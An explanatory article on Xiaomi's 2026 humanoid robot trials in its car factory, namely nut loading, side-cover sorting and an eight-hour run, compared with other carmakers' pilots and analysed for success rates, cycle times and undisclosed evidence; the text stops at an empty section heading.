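# Xiaomi's 2026 humanoid robot trial compared with humanoid pilots at other carmakers

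## Car factory work and how a robot trial is measured

A humanoid robot has two arms and a human-like upper body, and it stands on legs or rolls on wheels. Carmakers in China, the United States and Europe are testing these robots in their factories, mostly for picking up parts and putting them where a machine or worker needs them. In March 2026 Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and electric cars, reported on its blog that two humanoid robots had worked for three hours at a nut-loading station in its car factory with a success rate of 90.2% (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). The German carmaker BMW Group used a different measure, reporting that a robot from the American company Figure supported the production of more than 30,000 cars at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina.

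A success rate can't be converted into a car count, or the reverse. A success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded, so it shows how often the robot failed but not whether it would have kept working for a week. A car count measures what the whole line produced while a robot worked at one station. It doesn't show how many parts the robot misplaced or how often a person stepped in to help. Xiaomi's robots placed nuts while Figure's loaded sheet metal, so a fair comparison has to start with the difference between those tasks.

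### The layout of a car plant

Most car plants follow the same order. In the press shop, large presses stamp sheet metal into doors, roofs and side panels. Some plants also have a casting shop, which forms bigger pieces from aluminium. At Xiaomi's Beijing factory, one casting above the rear wheels replaces 72 parts that a conventional plant would weld together at 840 points, according to KrASIA's *China's Xiaomi takes on Tesla, armed with 1,000 EV factory robots*. The body shop welds panels and castings into a bare car body, and the paint shop coats it. Final assembly adds nearly everything else, including wiring, glass, seats, wheels, the motor and the battery. Parts logistics runs alongside these stages. People and vehicles unload parts, sort them into the order in which the line will need them (called sequencing) and carry them to the right station.

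Automation is very uneven across these areas. It is usually measured by the degree of automation, the share of process steps that machines carry out. In *Automation and Its Impact on Productivity and Workers*, Jürgens traced this share at Volkswagen's main plant in Wolfsburg from the 1960s to 2012. The press and paint shops reached almost complete automation in the 1990s, and the body shop rose well above 90%. Final assembly reached around 30% in the 1990s and stayed there. In a more recent estimate, Werner Geiger of the consultancy Agamus Consult puts final assembly in Western Europe at 20 to 35%, depending on plant and product (*How far can vehicle assembly automation really go?*, Automotive Manufacturing Solutions). Xiaomi's new plant also has a heavily automated body shop, where over 700 industrial robots handle all the critical processes, according to the Beijing Municipal Government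 (2025).

Carmakers have tried hard to automate assembly. In the early 1980s Volkswagen set out to automate 25% of assembly in a new hall at Wolfsburg, using long rows of linked machines. Jürgens recounts that the machines broke down often and could not handle the growing number of models and options, and that Volkswagen gave up the concept in 1997. Toyota automated assembly at its Tahara plant but judged the automation a failure and dismantled it.

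Many of the obstacles remain. *Project "HAutoMont"*, from the German machine tool research institute Fraunhofer IWU, lists several: pliable parts are awkward to screw together, each type of screw or clip may need its own tool, a short cycle leaves no time to change tools, and automated equipment takes up more floor space than a worker does. Lu Peng, who directs final assembly technology at the Chinese carmaker FAW, says in Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026) that conventional industrial robots follow preset programs and fixed paths, so they are poorly suited to a workplace that keeps changing. Geiger points out that if a fully automated station fails, large parts of the line can stop with it, including the people who work there.

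People also still work in the highly automated shops, doing the tasks that link one machine to the next. By Jürgens's count, about a third of the machine-related jobs in the Wolfsburg body shop that built the Golf still consisted of serving machines in 2015, for instance by feeding parts into them. At Spartanburg, automated transport robots bring almost all the material to the body-shop line, but someone still has to lift the sheet metal out of the rack and set it on the welding fixture. The robot at Xiaomi's nut station does a similar linking task. A feeder supplies the nuts, the robot only has to place them, and the station tightens them.

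Humanoid pilots have tended to focus on these gaps, a sensible choice because the object and its destination hardly change from one cycle to the next. That consistency also means that loading a fixture reliably is little evidence that a robot can fit a wiring harness. In most cases only people can do that job, even in the most advanced factories, according to the Gartner analyst Pedro Pacheco.

### How a humanoid robot learns a task

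The argument for humanoid robots is that factories are already built for human bodies. A conventional robot arm usually needs a station built around it, while a humanoid could in principle take a worker's place without changes to the station, then move to another job. Takayuki Ito, president of the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, says in its *Humanoid Robots* (2025) that he expects humanoids to complement existing types of robot, not replace them.

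Many newer humanoids run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) describes Xiaomi's own VLA, which has 4.7 billion parameters. The model takes the current camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state, such as its joint positions, and produces a "chunk", a short run of movements for both arms. After the robot carries out part of the chunk, the model computes the next one using new images. Each computation takes about 80 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, and the robot continues with the old chunk during that time to avoid pausing.

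Such a model learns most of what it needs for a particular task from human demonstrations. A person controls the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation, while a computer records the camera images and the robot's movements. Training then adjusts the network until it produces similar movements in similar situations. Demonstrations can take a lot of human time. Xiaomi collected 338 hours of them for taking apart Lego models and 400 hours for folding towels. Its later model, *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, needed fewer than 10 hours per task on average for four new tasks, including packing phones and loading laundry, but its overall success rate on the four was 75%, far below what a production line needs.

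In reinforcement learning, a robot or a simulated copy of it attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring movements more likely. Xiaomi Tech's *How Xiaomi's Tactile‑Enabled Robot Graduates from Lab to Automotive Assembly Line* credits this method with reducing the need for teleoperated demonstrations. Xiaomi also used it to teach the robot to balance, by randomly disturbing a simulated robot.

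Neither method fully prepares the robot before it reaches the factory. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes how engineers on site repeatedly ran the robot, studied its failures, recorded new demonstrations aimed at those failures, and retrained the model. Repetition is a separate problem, because a demonstration usually starts from a tidy scene and ends with the first success, whereas each cycle on a line starts from whatever the last one left behind. The South Korean company Tommoro Robotics found in *Habilis-β* (2026) that models trained on such separate episodes could do well in single trials but get worse quickly when they had to repeat the task without a break.

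### Cycle time, success rate and the rest

Cycle time can mean either the time a station has to complete its task once or the time it actually takes. Xiaomi's plant turns out a car every 76 seconds, so each station on that line has 76 seconds. A robot there waits if it finishes early and holds up everyone behind it if it takes longer. People in factories also use the German word "takt" for the pace that the line sets. Ford settled on a cycle of about a minute in the 1910s, and Jürgens notes that it remains a benchmark.

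Success rate is the share of attempted cycles that the robot completes correctly, and each company decides what "correctly" means. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, a cycle at Spartanburg counted only if the robot loaded all three sheet-metal parts correctly. Counting each part separately can give a higher rate for the same performance. If a robot places each part correctly 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets all three right in only about 97% of cycles. Figure's target was success in more than 99% of cycles per shift, which is not a measured result. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of the field, warns that the success rates in its table of industrial systems are self-reported, under conditions the companies defined themselves.

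An intervention is any occasion on which a person must pause, reset or correct the robot. Figure's goal was zero interventions per shift. Some failures don't require an intervention, such as when a robot drops a nut and picks up another. A robot may also complete every cycle but still need someone to free a stuck wrist between cycles.

Runtime is the number of hours a robot was operating. It can include time spent waiting for parts or standing still while a person walks past, so it is an upper limit on the hours of useful work. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) shows how to report the difference, using robots that inserted and soldered cables on a live electric-motor line in Pohang, South Korea. The researchers projected the output of an eight-hour shift from the robots' cycle time alone, and again from their actual pace on the line, which included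 pauses for safety and material handling. They also timed three experienced workers at the same job and reported how many of the finished motors passed quality control.

Teleoperation matters for measurement as well as for training. If a person steers the robot during a trial, the success rate largely reflects that person's skill. A company should therefore state whether the robot worked autonomously, because a video alone cannot show this.

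From the cycle time and the success rate anyone can estimate how often a robot fails:

average time between failures = cycle time ÷ (1 − success rate)

A robot with a 95% success rate fails once every 20 cycles on average, or every 20 minutes if each cycle takes 60 seconds. At 98% the same robot fails every 50 minutes, at 99% every 100 minutes, and at 99.9% about every 17 hours. *Xiaomi Humanoid Robots Begin Internships in Car Factories* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) reports a post in which Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, wrote that a real factory needs 10,000 successes in 10,000 tasks. At 76 seconds each, that is about 211 hours of work without a mistake.

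The formula assumes that the robot attempts one cycle after another, and it gives an average, so failures may still come in clusters. Results from Tommoro Robotics, which ran a humanoid on a logistics task for an hour, allow a rough check. The robot completed 124 tasks at a success rate of 82.7%, which implies about 150 attempts, or one every 24 seconds. The formula then gives a failure every 139 seconds, and Tommoro reported 137.4 seconds between interventions. These figures are close because the company counted an intervention whenever the robot ran out of time on a cycle. Interventions will be rarer than failures where a company lets the robot recover by itself or lets the line run on past a missing part.

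### Five stages of a pilot

The word "deployment" covers anything from an afternoon to a permanent job. Five stages separate the cases, and each calls for its own evidence.

1. A staged demonstration. The company picks the scene and shows the outcome, usually on video or at an event. There is no count of attempts, and often no statement about teleoperation.
2. Practice away from live production. The robot works in a laboratory or a training area, perhaps on a copy of a real station. The company may publish success rates or hours of training, but the parts do not go into cars for sale.
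3. A short trial at a live station. The robot handles parts for real cars at the pace of the line, for some hours or days. Good evidence names the station, the length of the run, the cycle time and the success rate.
4. Sustained shifts at a live station. The robot works whole shifts for weeks or months. A shift schedule, total runtime and a count of parts would support this, and interventions per shift would support it much better.
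5. Routine work under a commercial contract or as part of normal staffing. The plant relies on the robot and plans its workforce accordingly. The evidence is a contract for work (an order for robots is not enough), an acceptance test that the customer signed off, or a post that the plant no longer fills with a person.

BMW's procedure is similar. The BMW Group first assesses a robot on paper, then tests it in the manufacturer's laboratory on tasks from BMW's plants, then tries it briefly under production conditions, and then starts what it calls the pilot phase. The laboratory test corresponds to stage 2, the brief trial to stage 3, and the pilot phase to stage 4 if the robot works whole shifts over weeks or months. The stage does not depend on the number of robots, so a carmaker with one robot that works every shift for months (stage 4) is further along than one with a hundred humanoids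 in a training hall (stage 2).

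## Xiaomi's three-hour nut-loading trial, March 2026

On 2 March 2026 Xiaomi announced that its humanoid robots had finished a first test in its car factory, loading self-tapping nuts at one station for three hours without human control. The robots loaded the nuts correctly on both sides in 90.2% of cycles and met the line's fastest cycle time of 76 seconds, according to ChinaEVHome's *Xiaomi Humanoid Robot Hits 90.2% Success Rate in Auto Factory Pilot* (2026). Xiaomi posted the figures on the Chinese social network Weibo. The station is in the company's die-casting workshop, according to Humanoid.guide's *Xiaomi Deploys Humanoid Robot in EV Assembly Line*.

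Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, told CNBC that week at a trade show in Barcelona that two robots had completed about 90% of their assigned work in the three hours. TechRepublic's *Chinese Robot ‘Interns’ Hit 90% Success Rate in Factory Floor Test* (2026), which reports the interview, lists their tasks as installing nuts and moving materials. In the company's own statement, however, the 90.2% applies only to the nuts. Xiaomi was also trying out robots at a station for handling tote bins and another for mounting the front emblem, but the announcement contained no results for either.

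The trial fits stage 3, a short trial at a live station, and Xiaomi disclosed the basic evidence for that stage. Robotics and Automation News could not establish which car model the station was producing at the time.

### What the robots did, and what the station did

A self-tapping nut cuts its own thread as it turns. At this station the nuts go on the floor panel, after the casting machine has formed it. Xiaomi Tech describes the work in enough detail to separate the robot's share from the station's:

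1. An automatic feeder supplies the nuts.
2. The robot picks up a nut with its hand.
3. The robot places the nut on a fixture, where a locating pin holds it in position.
4. A sliding table and an automatic tightening unit take over, and the station fastens the nut.

The robot's work ends at step 3. Conventional machinery then turns each nut and controls how tight it gets, as it would if a person had loaded the nuts. "Screw-fastening" therefore overstates the robot's part, and so does "installing nuts" if readers take it to mean that the robot tightens them.

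Placing the nut is difficult because its splines, the ridges running along the inside of the hole, have to line up with the pin. The robot doesn't pick up every nut the same way round, so a movement that worked in one cycle can be slightly wrong in the next. The pin is also magnetic, which helps hold the nut once it is in place but pulls on it while the robot is still trying to line it up. Xiaomi Tech lists the typical failures: the splines catch on the pin and the nut jams partway, the nut sits loosely, or the robot misses the pin.

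When a nut sticks, a person turns it a little by feel until it drops. The robot has to detect that the nut is stuck, work out which way to move it, and finish within 76 seconds.

TechRepublic describes the robots as bipedal. In March they only stood in place at the nut station, according to *Xiaomi's Robots Show Their Four-Month "Internship" Results* (Xin, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168. A picture Xiaomi released with the results shows two robots with separate performance figures, which suggests that each robot served one side.

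### The control system

Xiaomi has published papers on the main parts of the system that controls the robot's hands and arms. None of the experiments took place at the nut station, and they used different robots, objects and definitions of success from those in the factory. The laboratory results help explain how the system works and where it is weak, but they can't confirm the 90.2% figure.

The base model is *Xiaomi-Robotics-0*, a vision-language-action (VLA) model with 4.7 billion parameters that combines two networks. The first, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, is an existing model that answers questions about images. Here it extracts information from the camera images and the instruction. The second network uses that information to turn random numbers into one second of movement, adjusting them in five steps. Xiaomi followed the model with *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* in July 2026.

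Xiaomi first trained the image model on robot recordings together with more than 80 million samples of images and text. The robot recordings trained it to predict movements, and the other samples preserved what it had already learned about objects. A version trained without the images and text scored zero on all ten tests of image understanding. Xiaomi then froze the image model and trained the movement network. Finally, it trained both on recordings from the robot that would do the job.

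The robot keeps moving while the model computes the next chunk of movements, so the new movements have to join smoothly onto the old ones. Xiaomi therefore gives the network the movements that the robot is already about to carry out, but the network can then learn to continue those movements and make little use of the camera images. To prevent this, Xiaomi let only the first movements of a new chunk draw on the old ones, so that the later movements have to depend on the images. In a towel-folding test, a version without this restriction often got stuck. After picking up two layers of towel by mistake, the robot shook the towel repeatedly without letting go to try a new grip. A robot that kept pushing a jammed nut would have much the same problem.

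The model did very well in simulation, completing 98.7% of tasks on LIBERO, a set of tests for a simulated robot arm. On CALVIN, which gives a simulated robot five instructions in a row, it completed an average of 4.80, and 4.75 in a setting absent from its training data. Xiaomi's tests on a real robot were more modest and used two six-jointed arms, with no touch sensing or reinforcement learning. In two half-hour runs, the robot folded 1.2 towels a minute, against about 1.0 for π0.5, a leading rival model. In the other real test, taking apart Lego models and sorting the bricks, the versions that paused to compute were slightly more accurate than those that kept moving, which reacted less quickly, gripped less precisely and sometimes sent bricks flying. Xiaomi thus gained speed but lost a little precision, and the nut station requires both.

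#### Correcting a grasp by touch

Cameras help least at the moment of contact, because the fingers hide the part. *TacRefineNet* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to correct a grasp by touch alone. The robot hand has five fingers, and each fingertip has an 11-by-9 grid of pressure sensors about a millimetre apart. The researchers first put the hand into the grasp they want, and a computer records the pressure pattern and finger positions as the target.

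When the robot later grasps the object, a network compares the new pressure pattern with the target and predicts how the wrist should move. The hand opens, the wrist moves, and the hand closes again. In the experiments the robot could repeat this up to five times.

The network learned entirely from simulation, using 156,007 simulated grasps of 15 plates, discs and rods. The researchers then tested it on a real hand, with ten attempts for each object. An attempt succeeded if the hand ended up close enough to the target in both angle and position. The results for a fixed target were:

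| Allowed error | Simulation, training objects | Real hand, training objects | Real hand, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° and 10 mm | 99.5% | 80.7% | 36.7% |
| 5° and 10 mm | 98.9% | 61.3% | 21.7% |
| 5° and 5 mm | 97.2% | 26.0% | 11.7% |

In simulation, the success rate hardly changes with the allowed error, but on the real hand it falls by two thirds between the loosest and the strictest criterion. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to sensor noise, imprecise movement and differences between simulated and real touch. Randomly changing targets were harder still, with 59.3% success on the training objects at the loosest criterion and 22.0% at the strictest.

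A nut that has to slide over a pin probably tolerates less than 5 millimetres of error, so this method as published could not have produced the factory result by itself. The object also stayed rigidly fixed in all the trials behind these success rates, whereas a nut moves with the hand once the robot has picked it up. For a fixed target, discs gave the worst results on the real hand, because a round object feels much the same however it is turned. This is a problem at the nut station, where the nut's rotation matters.

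In the factory, the robots combined touch with cameras and joint readings. Xiaomi Tech says that cameras alone became unreliable when the light changed or something blocked the view, and that touch alone could be misleading when the hand brushed against nearby equipment. It credits touch with a significant improvement in stability but gives no figures, such as the success rate at the same station with the touch sensors switched off.

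#### Practice with a human supervisor

Xiaomi also used reinforcement learning. Its method was probably close to the one in *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), since Xiaomi Tech's account of the trial links to that paper. The paper's robot worked with bolts scattered on a table. It had to stand a bolt upright, pick it up, and fit it into a partly hidden slot, and each step required millimetre accuracy.

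Training began with 20 demonstrations of each task. One network (the actor) learned from these to propose movements, and another (the critic) learned to estimate how likely a movement was to lead to success. The robot then practised on real bolts while a person watched. When it did something unsafe or unhelpful, the person corrected it with a 3D mouse, a controller that can steer the arm in any direction. Software also turned each correction into a short phrase such as "move to the right", and another network learned to adjust the robot's movements in response to these phrases. As practice continued, training relied less on imitating people and more on the critic's estimates.

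After 101 minutes of practice, the robot succeeded every time on all three tasks. But it completed 12 operations in a row only half the time. If each operation was independent and equally likely to fail, the success rate per operation was about 94% (0.944¹² ≈ 0.5). Tommoro Robotics found a similar drop between single trials and unbroken repetition.

Reinforcement learning needs a reliable way to tell whether an attempt worked. According to Xiaomi Tech, the nut station did this by combining readings from cameras, touch sensors and joints. In the bolt experiments, a person still had to stand by and correct the robot while it practised, which suggests that reinforcement learning reduces the time spent recording demonstrations more than it reduces the need for supervision. Such help during training is compatible with Xiaomi's claim that the robots worked autonomously during the three hours.

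#### Keeping the body steady

When a robot on legs reaches for a nut, its weight shifts. Xiaomi therefore runs a separate whole-body controller that puts balance first, then safety, then the task, then everything else. Each priority can use only the freedom of movement left by those above it. If stretching further for a nut would tip the robot over, the controller limits the stretch. It recalculates the best combination in less than a millisecond. Xiaomi combines it with a second controller, trained in simulation to keep the robot balanced.

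A robot that stands in one spot and handles small nuts puts little strain on such a system. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would work for a robot that walks between stations or lifts heavy parts.

### What 90.2% means at 76 seconds a cycle

We can estimate the number of cycles and failures from the duration, cycle time and success rate Xiaomi gave. Three hours is 10,800 seconds, enough for about 142 cycles of 76 seconds. At a failure rate of 9.8%, about 14 of those cycles failed, an average of one every 13 minutes (76 ÷ 0.098 ≈ 776 seconds).

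The estimate is based on the robots attempting a cycle every 76 seconds for the full three hours. They may have made fewer attempts, because 76 seconds is the line's fastest pace and the line may have slowed or stopped. At one attempt every 90 seconds, they would have made 120 attempts and failed about 12 times, or once every 15 minutes. If Xiaomi counted whole cycles and rounded correctly, the number of attempts can't have been exactly 142, because 128 successes would give 90.1% and 129 would give 90.8%, not the reported 90.2%. 129 successes in 143 attempts would fit, but so would 92 in 102.

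Any of these is a small sample. If there were about 142 independent attempts, each with the same chance of failing, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 84% to 94%. A second three-hour run with the same robots and software could easily have come out several percentage points higher or lower, so reporting the rate as 90.2% overstates the test's precision.

The 90.2% figure is also a strict one, because a cycle counted only if both sides succeeded, so a single side may have done better. If the two sides are equally reliable and fail independently, each succeeds about 95% of the time, because 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.902. Independence is an assumption, since a problem with the casting or the lighting could spoil both sides in the same cycle. Each side's rate would be 90.2% if failures always coincided and 95.1% if they never did. Reporting the sides separately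 could have produced a higher number, so Xiaomi deserves some credit for choosing the measure that matters to the production line.

The result is still poor by the standard of a production line. At a 90.2% success rate, the chance of an hour without a failure is under 1%, and an eight-hour shift at full pace would produce about 37 failures. Lei Jun requires 10,000 successes in 10,000 tasks, but the March rate would mean about 980 failures. A person would have to stay close to the station all day, which removes much of the reason for having a robot there. The rate had risen to 98% by July, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026).

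### What Xiaomi did not disclose

Xiaomi did not publish the number of attempts, so the counts above are estimates. It named typical failures without counting them, so readers cannot tell whether most failures came from nuts jamming on the pin or never reaching it. This affects any judgment of how soon the robots could improve, because fixing misses requires better aim and fixing jams requires a better sense of touch.

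Xiaomi also did not report how often a person stepped in. TechRepublic raised this point and asked whether the 90% included partly completed cycles. Xiaomi's more exact wording, success on both sides at once, suggests that a cycle with only one side done counted as a failure, but the company did not otherwise define success. If a robot dropped a nut, fetched another and placed it within the 76 seconds, the cycle may well have counted as a success. Counting such cycles would be a reasonable way to measure a station, but the robot's first-attempt rate would then be lower than 90.2%.

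What happened after a failure is also unknown. The station might have stopped until someone placed the missing nut. If so, 14 failures would have meant up to 14 interruptions, and it would be hard to see how the line kept its pace. Or the station might have sent the casting on for later repair. The robots could then have run for three hours without anyone touching them, with the repairs done elsewhere in the plant. "Three hours of continuous autonomous operation" could describe either case, depending on whether "continuous" refers to the robots or the line.

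No outside body checked the results. Xiaomi built the robots, owns the factory, chose the three hours and counted the successes. It could have run the test several times and announced the best attempt, though there is no evidence that it did. The disclosed failure rate of nearly 10% makes the result slightly more credible, since a company inventing a figure for publicity would probably have picked a better one. Three hours at one station would include little variation in parts, changes in lighting or unexpected clutter, and TechRepublic also noted that Xiaomi had not shown how the robots cope with these conditions.

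### "Interns" and the five-year plan

Lu told CNBC that Xiaomi's robots "weren't doing an official job, more like the interns". TechRepublic took this to mean that people were supervising them and could correct mistakes before they caused trouble. That is plausible, but Lu doesn't say in the quoted remarks how closely anyone watched the robots or how often they helped. The comparison to interns does show that the factory was not relying on the robots to staff the station, which rules out stage 5.

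Lu said that keeping up with the line was the biggest challenge and that the two robots managed it. Futurism's *Die Roboter* remarked that two people could undoubtedly do the task faster. If so, the extra speed would not help the line itself, but it could affect staffing. A worker who finished in 20 seconds could spend the rest of the 76-second cycle on another job, while a robot that needs the whole cycle can do only this one. Xiaomi reported that its robots met the time limit but did not say how much time they had to spare.

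According to TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots begin factory trials* (2026), Lei wrote in a social media post that the robots' success rates and mean time between failures were steadily improving. He gave no figure for the mean time between failures. Zhang and Xing report that in the same post he set out a plan to deploy large numbers of humanoids across Xiaomi's factories within five years, but conceded that the robots might look a bit "clumsy" for now.

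Lei announced the five-year plan in an interview before the end of 2025, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi says humanoid robots to be deployed across its factories* (2025), so it can't have been based on the results of the March 2026 nut-loading trial. The plan is a target, and Lei didn't specify how many robots it would involve or what success rate they would have to reach first. His example of progress was a different kind of automation, an X-ray machine with an AI vision model that inspects large castings in two seconds, ten times faster than people do. He also expected humanoid robots to move into homes later and to open a market worth a trillion yuan.

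Lu was more cautious about the business, telling CNBC that it was "too early to say" how big the market for robots would become. Xiaomi was not selling the model used in the trial. Xiaomi Tech wrote that wider industrial use still needs breakthroughs in working pace, pass rate, whole-body coordination and hand efficiency. The robots had met the 76-second limit, but Xiaomi Tech presumably listed pace because other stations require more movement in the same time than picking up a nut and putting it on a pin.

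## Xiaomi's factory robots from July to November 2026

On 14 July 2026, four months after the nut-loading trial, Xiaomi reported that its robots loaded the nuts correctly on both sides in 98% of cycles, up from 90.2%. The company said this was one percentage point below its human workers, whose rate *Xiaomi's Humanoid Robots "Intern" in Its Car Factory* (Zhong, 2026) gives as 99%. Xiaomi had also given the robots two new jobs, sorting side covers for the car's centre console and folding empty parts bins. According to TechNode, Xiaomi reported a 90% success rate for each.

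### The 98% result

Xiaomi does not seem to have published a cycle time with the 98%. Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi Has Turned Its Electric Car Factory into a School*, puts the 76-second cycle and the 98% side by side in the headline, but the article itself ties the 76 seconds to the March run. If the robots had longer than that in July, part of the improvement could simply come from having more time to work a stuck nut loose. If they still kept to 76 seconds, the rates convert as follows:

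| Success rate | Average time between failures | Failures in an eight-hour shift (about 379 cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| 90.2% (robots, March) | 13 minutes | 37 |
| 98% (robots, July) | 63 minutes | 8 |
| 99% (human workers) | 127 minutes | 4 |

The robots therefore failed about a fifth as often as in March. They still failed twice as often as people, although the two failure rates differed by only one percentage point.

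Xiaomi gave a success rate for the robots and a pass rate for the workers, which may not measure the same thing. A worker who drops a nut and picks up another still produces a part that passes, but Xiaomi didn't say whether it counted the same recovery by a robot as a success.

Christa, in *Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly*, lists other gaps that were also present in March: the number of cycles, the definition of an error, any rework or human help, and an independent review. The number of cycles matters a great deal at success rates this high. If Xiaomi repeated the three-hour test and the robots failed three times in 142 cycles, the success rate would be 97.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 94% to 99.6%, so the robots could be as good as people or several times worse. The improvement since March is more certain, because chance alone would rarely cut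 the failures from 14 to three.

Xiaomi kept comparing the robots to interns and described them as 1% short of a permanent job, according to ifeng Tech's *Lei Jun on the "Internship" of Xiaomi's Robots* (2026). That is a much lower standard than the 10,000 successes in 10,000 tasks that Lei Jun asked for in March. At the July rate, the robots would fail 200 of 10,000 tasks and the workers would fail 100. Xiaomi's own workers therefore don't meet Lei's standard unless it allows for mistakes that someone corrects before the car moves on.

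### Side covers and parts bins

Both new jobs are in the logistics area of the final assembly workshop. The side covers are large, irregular and flexible, so they can change shape when the robot lifts them. China.com's *New Progress in Xiaomi's Robot Factory Internship* (2026) describes the sorting. The robot takes a particular cover out of a bin and puts it into a particular slot on a rack cart opposite. The bin holds three rows of covers, and the robot has to lean in to reach the far row without losing its balance. Xin observed in Xiaomi's video that the robot steadies itself with a hand on the edge of the bin.

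Once the robot has a cover, it adjusts its grip with both hands, because a slight tilt in the hand can put the other end of a long part well out of place. If the cover catches on the slot, force sensing at the end of the robot's arm detects the resistance, and the robot changes the angle and tries again. The factory's software supplies the cover and slot numbers, which removes the risk of misreading them, as a person with a paper list might.

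In the bin-folding job, one robot places an empty bin in front of another, which pries open a pull ring and folds the bin. Before folding the second side, the second robot has to turn the whole bin so that the latch faces it. Xiaomi hopes a better hand will make this step unnecessary. After the bins are folded, the robots push a stack of them to its destination.

A 90% success rate means one attempt in ten failed, but the time between failures can't be calculated without a cycle time. A failure probably disrupts production less here than at the nut station, because the robots fill racks that go to the line later. A second attempt can take a few extra seconds without holding up a car, as long as the rack is ready in time.

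TechNode reported that the cover sorting was the first time any humanoid had worked for a long period on flexible parts in a car factory. China.com reported only that it was the first time for Xiaomi's robots. The evidence in July was an uncut 15-minute video, long enough to show the robot repeating the task but much shorter than a factory shift.

### The new robot and its hands

In August Xiaomi showed its new humanoid at the World Robot Conference. It walks on two legs, is 1.70 metres tall, weighs 66 kilograms and has 66 joints, according to a machine-translated report on the trading platform Webull, which calls it "Iron Dai". By then the robot had spent several months on the production line. At the conference it played a florist, adding scented sheets to bouquets before giving them to visitors. Xiaomi said that an AI model controlled these movements, not a preset script, according to eWeek's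 *Xiaomi's New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial*. This staged demonstration (stage 1) provides little information about the robot's factory work.

Xiang Diyun, who runs Xiaomi's robotics division, said at the conference that when choosing stations, the company generally avoids areas that industrial automation already covers and looks for jobs that ordinary automation probably can't take over within one or two years. The work should be manual and flexible, follow a complex procedure, and allow Xiaomi to track efficiency. Sorting bendy covers fits that description better than loading nuts, where a feeder supplies identical rigid parts.

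In October Xiaomi followed the robot with a new hand that can move in 21 independent ways. Its engineers studied assembly workers' movements to work out how the fingers should bend and how hard they should press. They collected data on 1,827 of the 2,579 written work procedures (about 70%) in 16 sections of the final assembly workshop, according to QbitAI's *Humanoid Robots Start Competing on Real Work* (2026). The data is for design and training, and Xiaomi has not claimed that the hand can carry out those procedures.

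### Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and its 100,000 hours

In July, Xiaomi also released *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a vision-language-action model trained on more than 100,000 hours of recordings. People made these recordings without robots, using handheld grippers and cameras in homes, shops, offices and industrial sites, and outdoors. It is therefore misleading to describe them as operational data linked to Xiaomi's own production, as Christa does, or as robot data, as Maxam (2026) does in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*.

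This method is much cheaper than teleoperation because a person only needs the gripper. Labelling so many hours by hand would be impractical, so Xiaomi cut the recordings into equal pieces and had another AI model describe what changed in each. Labelling the whole set this way took about two weeks. A second round of training, on about 10,000 hours of data, adapted the model to real robots and ordinary instructions. Over 7,200 of those hours came from Xiaomi's own robots working in household settings.

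The researchers trained versions of the model on different amounts of the handheld recordings, from none to about 20,000 hours. They then tested each version on storing shoes, packing bags, and tidying tables and sofas in rooms that were new to it. The success rate was 26% with no recordings, 53% with about 2,500 hours, and 75% with all 20,000. The last doubling of the data added six percentage points, a smaller gain than at first.

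In simulation, the model succeeded in 57.4% of kitchen tasks on the RoboCasa365 benchmark, against 46.6% for the best earlier model. It also scored highest on the precision tests in RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, but its success rate was only 18.8%. A factory robot trained for one station should do far better, but the model's broad experience doesn't give it the accuracy that assembly work needs.

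Xiaomi tested the model in its staff apartments, where a wheeled robot tidied three rooms for more than 30 minutes and completed over 50 tasks. According to IT Home's *Xiaomi Robots' "Two-Track Breakthrough"* (2026), which relays the company's November announcement, Xiaomi linked the model to the apartments but did not name the one that controlled its factory robots, so there is no good reason yet to credit the 100,000 hours with the factory results.

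### The eight-hour run

Xiaomi announced on 3 November, during the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, that its robots had attempted an eight-hour job for the first time. They worked at the side-cover station and met its production needs for the whole day. Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) calls the result an "initial validation", which matches Xiaomi's own cautious wording. ifeng Tech's *Latest Progress of Xiaomi's Robots Announced* (2026) attributes the run to the company's new-generation robot, presumably the one from August.

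QbitAI's account is the fullest and is openly enthusiastic. Two full-size humanoids worked side by side. Automated vehicles brought bins of covers, and the robots took out the covers, turned around and pushed them into narrow slots in a metal rack. The robots' scheduling system was connected to the vehicles and to the software that directs workshop production, so full carts left and empty ones arrived without anyone pressing a button.

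When a robot missed a cover or jammed one in a slot, it adjusted its wrist, pulled the cover back a little, lined it up again and pushed it in. When a cover fell, a smaller wheeled robot interrupted its own work to clear it up. This is an advance on a conventional robot arm, which would typically stop after such errors and wait for a person to reset it.

The station ran for eight hours, but the robots did not each work the whole time. When one ran low on power, it walked off to charge and the other covered the station alone. Maxam cites a post on a Japanese blogging site that puts the charging breaks at about three and six hours into the run. Xiaomi didn't say how many people normally work at the station. If only one does, it took two humanoids and a wheeled helper to do that person's job.

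Xiaomi published no success rate, parts count or number of interventions for the run. The robots could have "met production needs" despite dozens of failed attempts, as long as the station delivered every cover on time. At the line's fastest pace, the plant builds about 379 cars in eight hours. If the robots made one attempt per car and still failed 10% of the time, as in July, they would have failed about 38 times. Yet QbitAI reports that the safety staff standing nearby never stepped in. Without a count of failed attempts, it is unclear whether the robots had become much more reliable since July or whether they and their wheeled helper corrected nearly all of their own mistakes.

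### Doubts about the robots' autonomy

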